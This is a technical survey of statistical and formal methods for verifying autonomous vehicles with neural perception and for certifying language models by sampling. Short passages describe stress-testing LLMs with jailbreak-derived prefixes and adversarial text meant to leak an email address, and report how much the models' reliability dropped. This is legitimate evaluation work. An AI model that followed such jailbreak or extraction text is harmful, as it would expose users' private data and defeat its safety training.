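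Some of the error in the combined estimates is probably systematic rather than due to chance. Eight of the 28 gaps are larger than 0.043, the full simulations' maximum sampling error at 95% confidence. The combined estimates have sampling errors too, but the researchers give no confidence intervals for them. If both estimates had the precision of 1,000 plain runs, at most 5% of pairs should differ by more than 0.061, but five of the 28 do. On the five fixed routes, the combined estimate for the two safety requirements was too high in nine of ten cases and practically exact in the tenth, so it made the car look safer than the full simulations did. However, these ten cases share many of the same runs, so they are not independent of one another.

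The published figures also suggest that the routes did not all use the same primitives. Of the full simulations on S → X, a straight followed by an intersection, 66.5% met a requirement to nearly stop at most once, compared with 97.7% on a straight followed by a random choice of curve, intersection or roundabout. If a third of the runs on the random route had entered the same kind of intersection as on S → X, under the same conditions, at most 88.8% could have passed.

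In 15 minutes, the compositional method generated an average of 14.6 times as many runs as full simulation, because its runs are short. Its estimates differed from its own 1,000-run results by an average of 0.029, compared with 0.039 for full simulation. But this comparison shows only how quickly each method's estimates converge, and they may converge to a biased value. For both methods, the published 15-minute estimates differ from the results of the 1,000 full simulations by an average of 0.039.

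The 15-minute limit also applied to each primitive separately. When the four primitives had to share 15 minutes, the two methods nearly tied even by the first measure, at 0.038 and 0.039. The advantage therefore comes from reusing runs. A tester gains little on a single route but can reuse the same recorded pieces many times across dozens of routes.

The method assumes that the controller is memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. A perception system that tracks pedestrians from frame to frame violates this assumption unless the state includes the tracker's memory, because a run that starts at the intersection begins with that memory empty. The method also assumes that the states in which one piece ends overlap with those in which the next begins. If cars leave the straight at speeds from which no intersection run started, reweighting the intersection runs cannot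 make up for the missing ones. The density estimates also become unreliable when the state has many dimensions, so the method suits short descriptions such as speed and heading rather than camera images.

### Certifying language models by sampling

The same approach works for language models, where testers replace the scenario program with one that generates prompts. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) generates questions from a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "treats" connect entries such as drugs and diseases. The program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a multiple-choice question. It adds passages containing the answer and, in the harder version, shuffles the passages and inserts distracting ones. Since the path determines the correct answer, a program can mark the response.

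The researchers draw 250 prompts and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a correct answer. With k correct answers out of n and 95% confidence, the ends of the interval solve

P(k or more correct | p = lower end) = 0.025

P(k or fewer correct | p = upper end) = 0.025.

The Clopper-Pearson interval leaves out the values of p that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. It contains the true value of p at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. For 12 correct answers out of 200, it runs from 3.1% to 10.2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 15.6% for the same data because it does not account for results varying less when p is near 0 or 1.

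In the April 2025 version of the paper, the average interval for GPT-4o's probability of answering general-knowledge questions correctly was 0.80 to 0.89 without distracting passages, and 0.62 to 0.74 with distracting passages and shuffling. The averages cover 50 sets of questions, each starting from a different entry in the knowledge graph. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, but the method does not depend on the model. The latest version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), still draws independent prompts from programs over knowledge graphs and bounds the probability of a correct answer.

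Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, apply the method to a requirement that compares responses. They give a model prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as whether an engineer is a man or a woman, and a program checks the responses for bias. Each certificate uses 50 samples, so even 50 unbiased results out of 50 give an interval of 0.93 to 1. Many of the tested models scored at or near this limit, so the test could not rank them.

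The intervals also estimate how often the checking program reports bias, which may differ from how often people would see it. In one of the two datasets, the program agreed with human judges in 76% of cases. Drawing more prompts would narrow the intervals but would not correct the program's errors.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if a harm is so rare that it never appears in the sample, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on its probability is zero. After 200 harmless responses, the interval runs from 0 to 1.8%, which is consistent with a model that never causes harm and with one that does so once in a hundred responses.

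### Who chooses the distribution

The tester chooses the distribution, and this choice can affect the result more than sampling error does. In the bias study, the researchers put extra text before each prompt. When the text consisted of random tokens, the average interval for Mistral-7B was 0.92 to 1. When it was based on known jailbreaks, which are texts written to defeat a model's safety training, the average interval was 0.22 to 0.42. Both results are valid, but the first applies to meaningless noise and the second to users who are trying to provoke the model.

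*Lumos*, by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), is a language for writing such specifications. The researchers used it with Scenic and a driving simulator to question models that take both images and text. The table gives the intervals for the probability that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly, based on 200 samples each:

| Question | Clear weather | Hard rain |
|---|---|---|
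| Is a right turn possible? | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Is it necessary for the vehicle to stop here? | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.90 |
| Does a building block the vehicle's route? | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.91 |

Rain made the model much worse at the first question and better at the second. The road was clear in every right-turn scene, so the specification counted each "no" as a failure. Chaudhary and colleagues call the failures unsafe, but in the example they show, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor, which is overcautious rather than dangerous. For the stopping question, the correct answer depends on whether a barrier is ahead. A model that always answered "stop" would score 50% if half the scenes contained a barrier and 90% if nine in ten did.

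A single overall figure can hide such choices. On the right-turn question, the model was correct in 83.2% of clear scenes and 6.0% of rainy ones. Its overall accuracy would be 75% if a tenth of the scenes were rainy and 45% if half were. When testers publish the two rates separately, readers in a wet climate can recalculate the overall accuracy without rerunning the model. The recalculation works only for conditions the testers recorded, and only if their rainy scenes resemble the reader's own.

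The estimated failure rate also depends on the distribution of the model's outputs. Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether Qwen-3 (4B) would keep an email address private when adversarial text preceded the request. With one response per prompt under the model's default settings, the interval for the probability of keeping it private was 0.94 to 0.99. They then combined sampling with Beaver, a tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of a leak across all the responses a model might generate to one prompt. Averaged over sampled prompts, these bounds put the probability of keeping the address private between 0.52 and 0.76. A developer who fixes the settings may reasonably rely on the first result, but users who can change them may get responses that the first test did not sample.

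## Turning measured recognition errors into a probabilistic model of the whole system

Estimating a failure rate by simulation takes many runs of the complete system, and a tester who changes the controller has to repeat them. Engineers can avoid most of these runs if they know how often the perception component mistakes each true condition for another. They put these error rates into a small probabilistic model of the controller and its surroundings, and a program then calculates the chance of an unsafe event.

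### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

Developers routinely record a network's mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true condition and a column for each answer. If a detector finds the pedestrian in 950 of 1,000 frames that contain one, the "pedestrian" row holds 950 and 50. Dividing by the row total gives a detection rate of 95% and a miss rate of 5%.

These rates go into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. A state describes the true situation, such as the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. At every step, the model draws the network's answer from the row for the true state. The controller chooses an action based on that answer, and the action takes the system to its next state. Let α(s, y) be the rate at which the network gives answer y in state s. The probability of moving from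 s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) · [the controller's action for answer y takes s to s′],

where the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if not. The camera and the network enter the model only through α, so the model can be small even if the network has millions of parameters. A probabilistic model checker, such as the program PRISM, then calculates the total probability of all paths to an unsafe state without sampling any runs.

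### Three missed frames in a row

Suppose a car brakes too late if its detector misses a pedestrian in three consecutive frames. If the detector misses 5% of the time and the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³ = 0.000125. But a dark coat that causes a miss in one frame can cause another in the next, so the misses aren't independent. If the detector misses again 60% of the time after a miss, the probability is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, which is 144 times as high.

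The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, so the chain can represent the difference only if its state records whether the detector missed the previous frame. To keep the overall miss rate at 5%, the probability of a miss after a detection must be about 2.1%. Over one second of video (30 frames), this chain gives a 20% chance of at least one run of three misses, compared with 0.3% for independent frames.

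The gap widens for longer runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a braking system whose tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. At the same rates, the probability of fourteen misses in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if frames are independent and 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ if they are not.

According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), overestimates of distance in neighbouring frames are likely to be positively correlated, and independence is the most optimistic case. In the simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps between detections were short. Once the detection rate reached about 75%, raising it further did not prevent more collisions.

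### Carrying sampling error through the model

The miss rate is an estimate. For 50 misses in 1,000 independent frames, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. An interval Markov model stores this range instead of a single number, and the model checker finds the highest probability of the unsafe event over all values in the model's ranges. If the frames are independent, the worst-case probability of three misses in a row is 0.065³, or about 0.00027.

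That is more than twice the original figure but still far below 0.018. The interval is for the average miss rate. The miss rate after a previous miss is 60%, far outside that interval, so that rate needs its own interval. If another miss followed 30 of the 50 misses, the 95% interval for that rate is 45% to 74%. If the probability of the first miss is 5%, the probability of three misses in a row is between 0.010 and 0.027.

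Correlation also makes the data less informative. In this example, 1,000 consecutive frames determine the miss rate only about as precisely as 267 independent ones, so calculating the interval as if all 1,000 were independent makes it too narrow.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built a Markov chain for TaxiNet, the experimental Boeing system that Fremont and colleagues tested with VerifAI. Its network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The researchers divided the aircraft's heading into left, straight and right, and its distance from the centreline into five bands, the middle one extending 1.6 metres to either side. The controller steers left, steers right or goes straight. The unsafe events are moving more than 8 metres from the centreline and turning more than 35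 degrees away from the centreline's direction.

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images, which gave this confusion matrix for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Network answers left | Network answers straight | Network answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network's errors are asymmetric. It may misclassify an aircraft that points right as pointing left, and the controller then steers the aircraft even further right. In the model, this error accounts for nearly all the risk of turning too far.

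The researchers also tested a run-time check that looks for patterns of activity inside the network. These patterns came from a separate set of 5,554 images, where they accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed.

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the resulting probabilities of an unsafe event. The last two rows below come from working through their published model for three control steps, starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

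| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance band | 37.6% | 34.2% |
| Wrong heading | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong distance band when on the centreline | 15.8% | 9.1% |
| Wrong heading when pointing right | 48.4% | 36.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway within three steps | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far within three steps | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The check removes only a modest share of the network's errors, but it helps most in the states where errors are dangerous, and it more than halves both risks in the model.

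The calculation assumes that each new image passes or fails the check independently of the others, which makes the chance of ten failures in a row about 3 in 100 million. If a failure were followed by another 90% of the time, the chance would be 7%, and the system would abort often. Such repetition is plausible because Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's failures to shadows and a runway crossing, which stay in view from one image to the next. The model also treats errors in distance and heading as independent of each other.

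PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse a run of about 30 steps, but FACT, the tool the researchers used to calculate confidence intervals, could not go beyond three control steps within two hours. Even for three steps, they had to leave out every type of mistake that was absent from the data. For example, none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left led to the answer "right", but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.14%. In the one comparison they could complete, including such mistakes changed the interval very little.

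### Sequences of scenarios

A single confusion matrix averages over conditions in which the network may behave very differently. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft in a dark image was centred and pointing straight, the network classified it as pointing left more often (621 images) than straight (499).

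The researchers built a separate Markov chain for each lighting condition. They define a scenario as one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20, and summarise it by two tables. Table b gives the probability of an unsafe event from each starting state, and table A gives the probability of ending in each safe state. For one scenario after another, the combined tables are

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂.

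The second formula adds the chance of failing in the first scenario to the chance of surviving it and then failing in the next, given where the aircraft ended up after the first. Pomalapally and colleagues join pieces of road in a similar way, but they have to reweight simulated runs, whereas here the number of states is finite and the sums are exact. Calculating the tables for TaxiNet took 80 seconds, after which analysing any sequence of scenarios took little computation.

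The next table shows the highest probability of an unsafe event over two scenarios. The starting condition must hold with probability at least 0.9, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the rest.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts on the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.455 |
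| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.613 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 | 0.399 |

For a centred start, the single matrix makes the system look ten times as dangerous as it is in bright light and a little over half as dangerous as it is in the dark. Using this matrix amounts to choosing the lighting at random at every step, so it can change from one frame to the next.

Designers may not know the order of the scenarios in advance, so Watson and colleagues look for a condition φ on the starting states that every scenario restores if nothing goes wrong. If each scenario that starts under φ fails with probability at most ε, then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright scenarios alone, φ can be strict enough for ε = 0.01, so ten in a row fail with probability at most 9.6%. For bright and dark scenarios in any order, the researchers proved the rule with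 ε = 0.306. The bound then reaches 84% after five scenarios, which is too high to be useful.

They also modelled a small racing car from the F1Tenth competition. A network processes readings from a laser sensor, and the scenarios are left turns, right turns and straights. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or takes more than 30 steps to complete a segment. From a good start, the probability of failure was at most 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. Watson and colleagues conclude that the car may be acceptable on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives anticlockwise.

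The researchers proved that the probability of failure on straight segments is zero, however many the car drives. The proof assumes that any mistake absent from the data is impossible. The model also gives the controller perfect information about which type of segment the car is on. The researchers advise treating the error probabilities with caution because the models are so simplified.

### Checking whether a new environment fits the model

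Dividing the data by lighting helps only with conditions that the designers have sampled. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a test of whether the model still fits when the system moves to a new environment. The method has three steps.

1. **Abstraction.** They divide the possible states into small tiles, place the system in each one and record the network's estimates. Clopper-Pearson intervals then give a range for the rate of each estimate. To model the controller, they calculate where the corners of a tile can move in one step and allow every tile in that range as the next state.
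2. **Verification.** PRISM searches all the permitted rates and next states for the combination that makes the requirement φ least likely to hold. This gives a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run satisfies φ.
3. **Validation.** They collect runs in the new environment and count the estimates in each tile. Before seeing these data, they treat all possible sets of rates as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of rates is in the light of the counts. They draw many sets from it, and the share that lies inside the model's intervals is the confidence that the tile fits.

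For the original environment, the guarantee has one probability inside another:

Pr_data[ Pr_run(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability is about runs of the system, and the outer one is an ordinary confidence level, which concerns the data used to build the model. For a new environment, the intended guarantee is

Pr_posterior[ Pr_run(the run in the new environment satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

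The outer probability is now a degree of belief given the new data. For example, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, one should be at least 80% confident that at least 90% of runs in the new environment satisfy φ.

In the first case study, an agent had to reach a target on a square of 12 by 12 units without hitting either of two barriers. It knew its own position but had only noisy estimates of the target's. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates for each. With α = 0.05, the lower bound on the probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a point near the target.

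Peper and colleagues then tested the validation step on fourteen sets of runs. The four sets from the original environment, where the agent always succeeded, received confidences between 0.65 and 0.78. The other ten came from environments in which the estimates were systematically off, and all received 0.0000. The two groups were easy to tell apart, because the agent succeeded in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs in the shifted environments. The researchers left out milder shifts because they could not determine whether the model should still count as valid under them.

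The second case study was the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car must build up momentum between two hills to climb one of them. A network estimated the car's position from noisy pictures. With 1,008 tiles and 100 pictures per tile, the lower bound on the probability of reaching the top was 0.9991 from two reported states. In both, the car is already well up the final slope and moving at or near top speed, so it needs only a few more steps. The researchers validated this model only at the original noise level, so the method's only test on new environments involved no images.

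In both case studies, a smaller α widened the intervals, which made a new environment more likely to fit them but lowered the safety bound. Tile size also had a large effect. In the target-reaching task, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit to 0.5 raised the bound from 0.036 to 0.9998. The system itself had not changed, so the low bound came from the coarse model.

The reported confidences do not quite support the nested guarantee. The published algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles and α = 0.05, up to 29 tiles could on average have a wrong interval, whereas the guarantee requires every interval to be right. For the validation step, Peper and colleagues report the median confidence over all tiles, because tiles with few data lower the minimum. But if just ten tiles each fit with a probability of 0.78, the chance that all ten fit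 is only 8%. The median is therefore not the γ that the formula requires, though it can still signal that the environment has changed.

### Error rates that vary within a state

Even a correct interval can mislead if one state covers situations with different error rates. Suppose a detector recognises an obstacle with probability 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, and the model treats this whole stretch as one state. With enough data, the interval narrows around the average of 50% and excludes the true probability at both distances.

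Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) respond by widening the interval in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They use logistic regression to fit a smooth curve to the detection rate as a function of distance. For each state, they extend the Clopper-Pearson interval on both sides by the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values in that state. In the example, this difference is 24 percentage points, so the interval becomes roughly 26% to 74% and covers every rate in the stretch. They also divide the permitted risk of error among all the states, which Peper and colleagues do not.

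The researchers tested this on an emergency braking system with the detector YOLO11 in CARLA. They drove towards a stationary car 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 images for the model. To estimate the true risk, they ran the braking system 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. Of these runs, 330 ended in a crash, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the crash probability.

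For every state width tested, the model's range of safety probabilities contained the measured one. Without the widening, it did so only when the states were narrow. The range from a model that used the measured detection rates as exact numbers never contained it. However, the widened range is wide when the states are large, and narrower states leave fewer images for each state.

The proof assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each state as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues say this largely held in their experiments but leave a theoretical analysis of it to future work. The intervals are also calculated as if the images were independent. Each of the 500 drives gave about 360 images, or roughly nine in a five-metre stretch, all showing the same red car. If the detector tends to fail on neighbouring images together, the true sampling error is larger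 than calculated.

### Conditions outside the model

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two ways test data can stop matching real use. A new controller changes how often the system visits each state but not the error rates within each state, so the old confusion matrix still applies. A change in the environment, such as different weather, changes the error rates themselves. The distinction is less sharp when states are coarse. For example, if a new controller keeps an aircraft near the edge of a distance band instead of the middle, the average error rate in that band may change.

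One method uses interval error rates in a shield that blocks unsafe actions while the system is running. The shield tracks which true states are plausible given the network's answers so far, and allows an action only if it is safe with sufficient probability under every permitted set of rates. In four case studies, including TaxiNet, the shield and its variants improved safety over existing methods, but the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The guarantee holds only if the true rates lie within the intervals. The rates may vary from step to step inside those limits, but a 60% chance of missing again after a first miss would fall outside an interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

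An engineer can assume only a maximum error, as reachability methods do, instead of using individual error rates. An engineer who does use the rates needs to know which conditions make errors persist. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) identifies correlation in the observations as the key technical concern in modelling missed detections. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) propose a safety argument based on patterns of errors, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames. They bound the rate of each pattern separately for each condition that affects perception.

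This works only for conditions that someone has listed. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians wear reflective strips, and that a detector misses these pedestrians in every frame but never misses anyone else. If all pedestrians appear in equally many frames, its miss rate is 5%, as in the first braking example. But the chance of missing a pedestrian three times in a row is also 5%, 400 times what it would be if misses were independent between frames, and it stays at 5% for a run of any length. A model with a separate state for the strips would account for this, but one that includes only speed and distance would predict that the car almost always brakes in time.

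## Bounding perception error and computing where the system can go

To use an interval Markov model, engineers need to know how often each error occurs and whether it persists from one image to the next. They need neither if they bound the size of the error instead. From past runs, they calculate a limit that the errors in a new run will stay within with, say, 95% probability. They then use the known dynamics of the vehicle to prove that no sequence of errors within this limit leads to an unsafe state. Because the proof covers every such sequence, it holds whether the errors persist or change at every step.

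The approach suits perception components that estimate a quantity, such as a car's position in its lane, but not a detector that misses a pedestrian altogether, because a missed detection has no size to bound. An early version, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), covers systems whose dynamics engineers understand well but whose camera images are too complex to model.

### From an error bound to a reachable set

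Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is x metres to one side of the centreline. Its perception component reports x + v, where the error v lies between −b and b. At each step, the controller removes half of the reported distance, so the next position is

x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v.

If the aircraft is at most r metres from the centreline now, it will be at most 0.5r + 0.5b metres away after the next step. The table shows this limit over three steps for an aircraft that starts within 1 metre:

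| Error bound b | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 1 m | 0.7 m | 0.55 m | 0.475 m |
| 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 2 m | 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.75 m | 1.875 m |

If the aircraft must stay within 1.5 metres, the proof succeeds for the two smaller error bounds. With a bound of 2 metres, the proof fails at the second step, although a real aircraft might never encounter the worst error twice in a row.

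The reachable sets in this example are exact. Realistic dynamics involve curves, so reachability tools enclose the true set in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess accumulates from step to step, which makes a tight error bound more valuable.

### Calculating the bound from past errors

Conformal prediction supplies the bound. Suppose an engineer has measured one error in each of N past runs. The error in a new run is exchangeable with them if the N + 1 errors were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. It is among the k smallest with probability k/(N + 1), and in that case it does not exceed the k-th smallest past error. To make this probability at least 1 − α, the engineer chooses

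k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest. With 19 it is the largest. With 18, the formula asks for the 19th smallest of 18 errors, so no finite bound has the guarantee.

The argument does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution. But, as with independent draws, frames from the same drive do not count as separate past errors.

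A proof over 100 time steps needs an error bound that holds at every step. One option is to calculate a separate bound for each step and add up the risks of failure (the union bound). For an overall probability of 95%, each bound may fail with probability 0.05/100 = 0.0005. A finite bound then requires (N + 1) × 0.0005 ≥ 1, where N is the number of calibration runs, so N must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 runs, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step in any run.

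Another option is to record only the largest error in each run. Nineteen runs are then enough, but a single difficult moment determines the bound for the entire run. In 2024, Cleaveland, Lee, Pappas and Lindemann published a compromise that gives each time step its own weight, so large errors at difficult moments do not loosen the bound at easier ones.

### Regions of state with their own bounds

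Perception errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. Suppose the aircraft's perception error is at most 0.4 metres when it is within 1 metre of the centreline, but can reach 2 metres when it is farther away. The proof fails with a single bound of 2 metres but succeeds with a separate bound for each region, because an aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline never enters the region with large errors.

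*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) introduced this idea and tested it on the mountain car. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extended it to regions in several dimensions. For each region, they record the largest error in each run while the vehicle is there, then calculate a conformal bound from these values. The regions share the total risk α, so the union bound sums over regions instead of time steps. With seven regions and equal shares, 139 runs through each region are enough for finite bounds, however many steps a run has.

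A genetic algorithm chooses the borders. Each candidate is a set of straight cuts through the state space and a share of α for each region. Its score is the sum of the error bounds over all the recorded states, and lower is better. Frequently visited regions count for more, and so do early steps, because an early error has longer to grow. The search starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half, then refills the population by mixing the cuts of pairs of survivors and changing some at random. Geng and colleagues choose the borders with one set of runs and calculate the bounds with another. If they used the same runs for both, the borders could fit chance features of those runs, and a new run would no longer be exchangeable with them.

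Regions make the reachability calculation harder. If the aircraft may be anywhere from 0 to 1.2 metres from the centreline, its reachable set spans both regions. The inner part leads to positions between −0.2 and 0.7 metres, and the outer part to positions between −0.5 and 1.6 metres. The tool has to follow both branches, and each may split again at the next border.

To limit the number of branches, the researchers group those whose midpoints are close together and replace each group with one set that encloses it. This is safe because the enclosing set contains every state in the group. It may also contain states that no branch could reach, so merging saves time but makes the result less precise.

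### The mountain car and the racing car

Geng and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two systems. In the first, the mountain car, a network estimated the car's position from blurred 400-by-600-pixel greyscale images, and the proof covered 90 steps. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. A network processed 21 readings from a laser sensor, a filter combined the network's estimates over time, and the controller always steered fully left or fully right. This proof covered 50 steps, or five seconds of driving.

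The table compares regional bounds with the best results from the 2024 time-based method. The last column gives the share of 2,000 test runs whose errors stayed within the bounds. The target was 95% in every case.

| System and bounds | Total size of the reachable sets | Distance from the wall | Computing time | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 regions | 9.845 | – | 116 hours | 95.1% |
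| Mountain car, 4 regions | 5.266 | – | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Mountain car, 7 regions | 4.360 | – | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Mountain car, time-based | 5.508 | – | 48 hours | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 hours | 97.5% |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 19.82 cm | 196 hours | 94.6% |

For the mountain car, using seven regions made the sets 21% smaller than the time-based method did but took five times as long. Using two regions gave much worse results than using none. For the racing car, the sets shrank by only half a percent and the proven distance from the wall grew by about a centimetre, though the researchers call the improvement significant. When every region had an equal share of α, the racing car's sets were larger than the best time-based ones. Given the 97.5%, the regional bounds seem to have been looser than necessary, a known drawback of the union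 bound.

Merging had a larger effect. With at most 25 branches per step, the racing car's proof took 49 hours and established a distance of only 9 centimetres from the wall. With a limit of 100, it took 109 hours and established 21 centimetres. A limit of 500 tripled that time without increasing the distance.

In the mountain car proof, the paper describes dividing the starting range, from −0.55 to −0.45, into 200 pieces of width 0.0001. These would cover only a fifth of the range, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

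### What the 95% refers to

Geng and colleagues prove that a run with a random starting state and random perception errors stays inside the reachable sets with probability at least 95%. This probability is an average over runs, so it may be lower for a particular starting state.

The mountain car starts at a random position between −0.55 and −0.45. Suppose the network exceeded its error bound in every run that started between −0.455 and −0.45 and in no others. These starting positions make up 5% of the range, so about 95% of test runs would stay within the bounds and the guarantee would hold. But the proof would never apply to a car that always started at −0.452. That car might still reach the top, because exceeding an error bound does not by itself cause a failure.

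Dividing the state space into regions does not remove this problem, because the regional bounds also hold only on average over runs. An engineer could divide the starting range into 20 parts and calibrate each one separately, but each part would need its own calibration runs, and the guarantee would still hold only on average over runs that start in that part.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. If an engineer uses the largest of 19 errors as the bound, there is a 0.9^19 = 13.5% chance that fewer than 90% of new runs will stay within it. By the formula for tests without failures, the engineer needs 59 runs to have 95% confidence that at least 95% of new runs will stay within the largest past error. With 1,500 calibration runs and a single bound, the share varies much less, usually between about 94% and 96%. The theorem assumes the bounds are valid and does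 not account for this variation.

The calibration runs must also use the same controller and conditions as the new run. Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a distribution shift because the network was trained on sharp ones. However, the calibration images were blurred too, so the guarantee covers this blur but not changes after calibration.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the requirement and calculate how accurate perception must be for the proof to succeed. In the taxiway example, an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline stays within that distance if 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5b ≤ 1.5, which means b ≤ 1.5. A perception component is therefore accurate enough if its error never exceeds 1.5 metres, and testers can use this limit as its specification.

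Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a specification a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every environment considered, the component's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its requirement whichever permitted estimates the controller receives.

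A wider contract is easier for the perception component to satisfy, but makes it harder to prove that the system meets its requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the weakest sufficient condition from the requirement alone. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also uses data from the perception component. Its algorithm fits a contract to sampled estimates and computes the reachable sets. If a set lies partly outside the required region, the algorithm divides the starting states, removes environments where perception is poor, and fits a new contract. If a set lies completely outside, it reports a counterexample.

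They applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. The aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and must stay inside a series of shrinking rectangles. A network finds known points on the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. They varied the ambient light's brightness from 0.2 to 1.2 and the sun's angle from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

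After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which the proof succeeded. It removed many conditions with brightness below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed some with nearly normal brightness, between 0.95 and 1.1, when the sun's angle was between 0.25 and 0.4 radians, because glare hid the runway points. At the same angles, the sun made up for low brightness, between 0.4 and 0.6, so perception remained reliable. Engineers would probably not have guessed this pattern. In simulation, all 30 landings under the accepted conditions met the requirement, and 8 of 10 under the removed conditions violated it.

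The link between the proof and these landings is weaker than it appears. The researchers aimed for 90% conformance and used 40,000 samples, of which 92.4% satisfied the contract. They justify the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a contract fixed in advance, but the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. The 30 simulated landings are a better check because they produced about 30,000 new estimates, of which 98.6% satisfied the contract.

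Even so, about 14 of the 1,000 estimates in an average landing fell outside the contract, and the proof holds only if every estimate satisfies it. Only one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable sets, probably because those sets allow for the worst permitted error at every step and an occasional larger error makes little difference. The proof does not cover these larger errors, so the evidence that the aircraft lands safely comes mainly from the simulations. All 30 runs succeeded, which supports a success rate of at least 90.5% at 95% confidence.

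*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses contracts while the system is running. From each observation, the method infers which true states are possible under the contract, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. If the taxiway aircraft is estimated to be 0.9 metres from the centreline and the error bound is 0.4 metres, the controller acts as if the aircraft were 1.3 metres away. This method also relies on data to check that perception conforms to the contract.

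### ScenicProver and its three kinds of evidence

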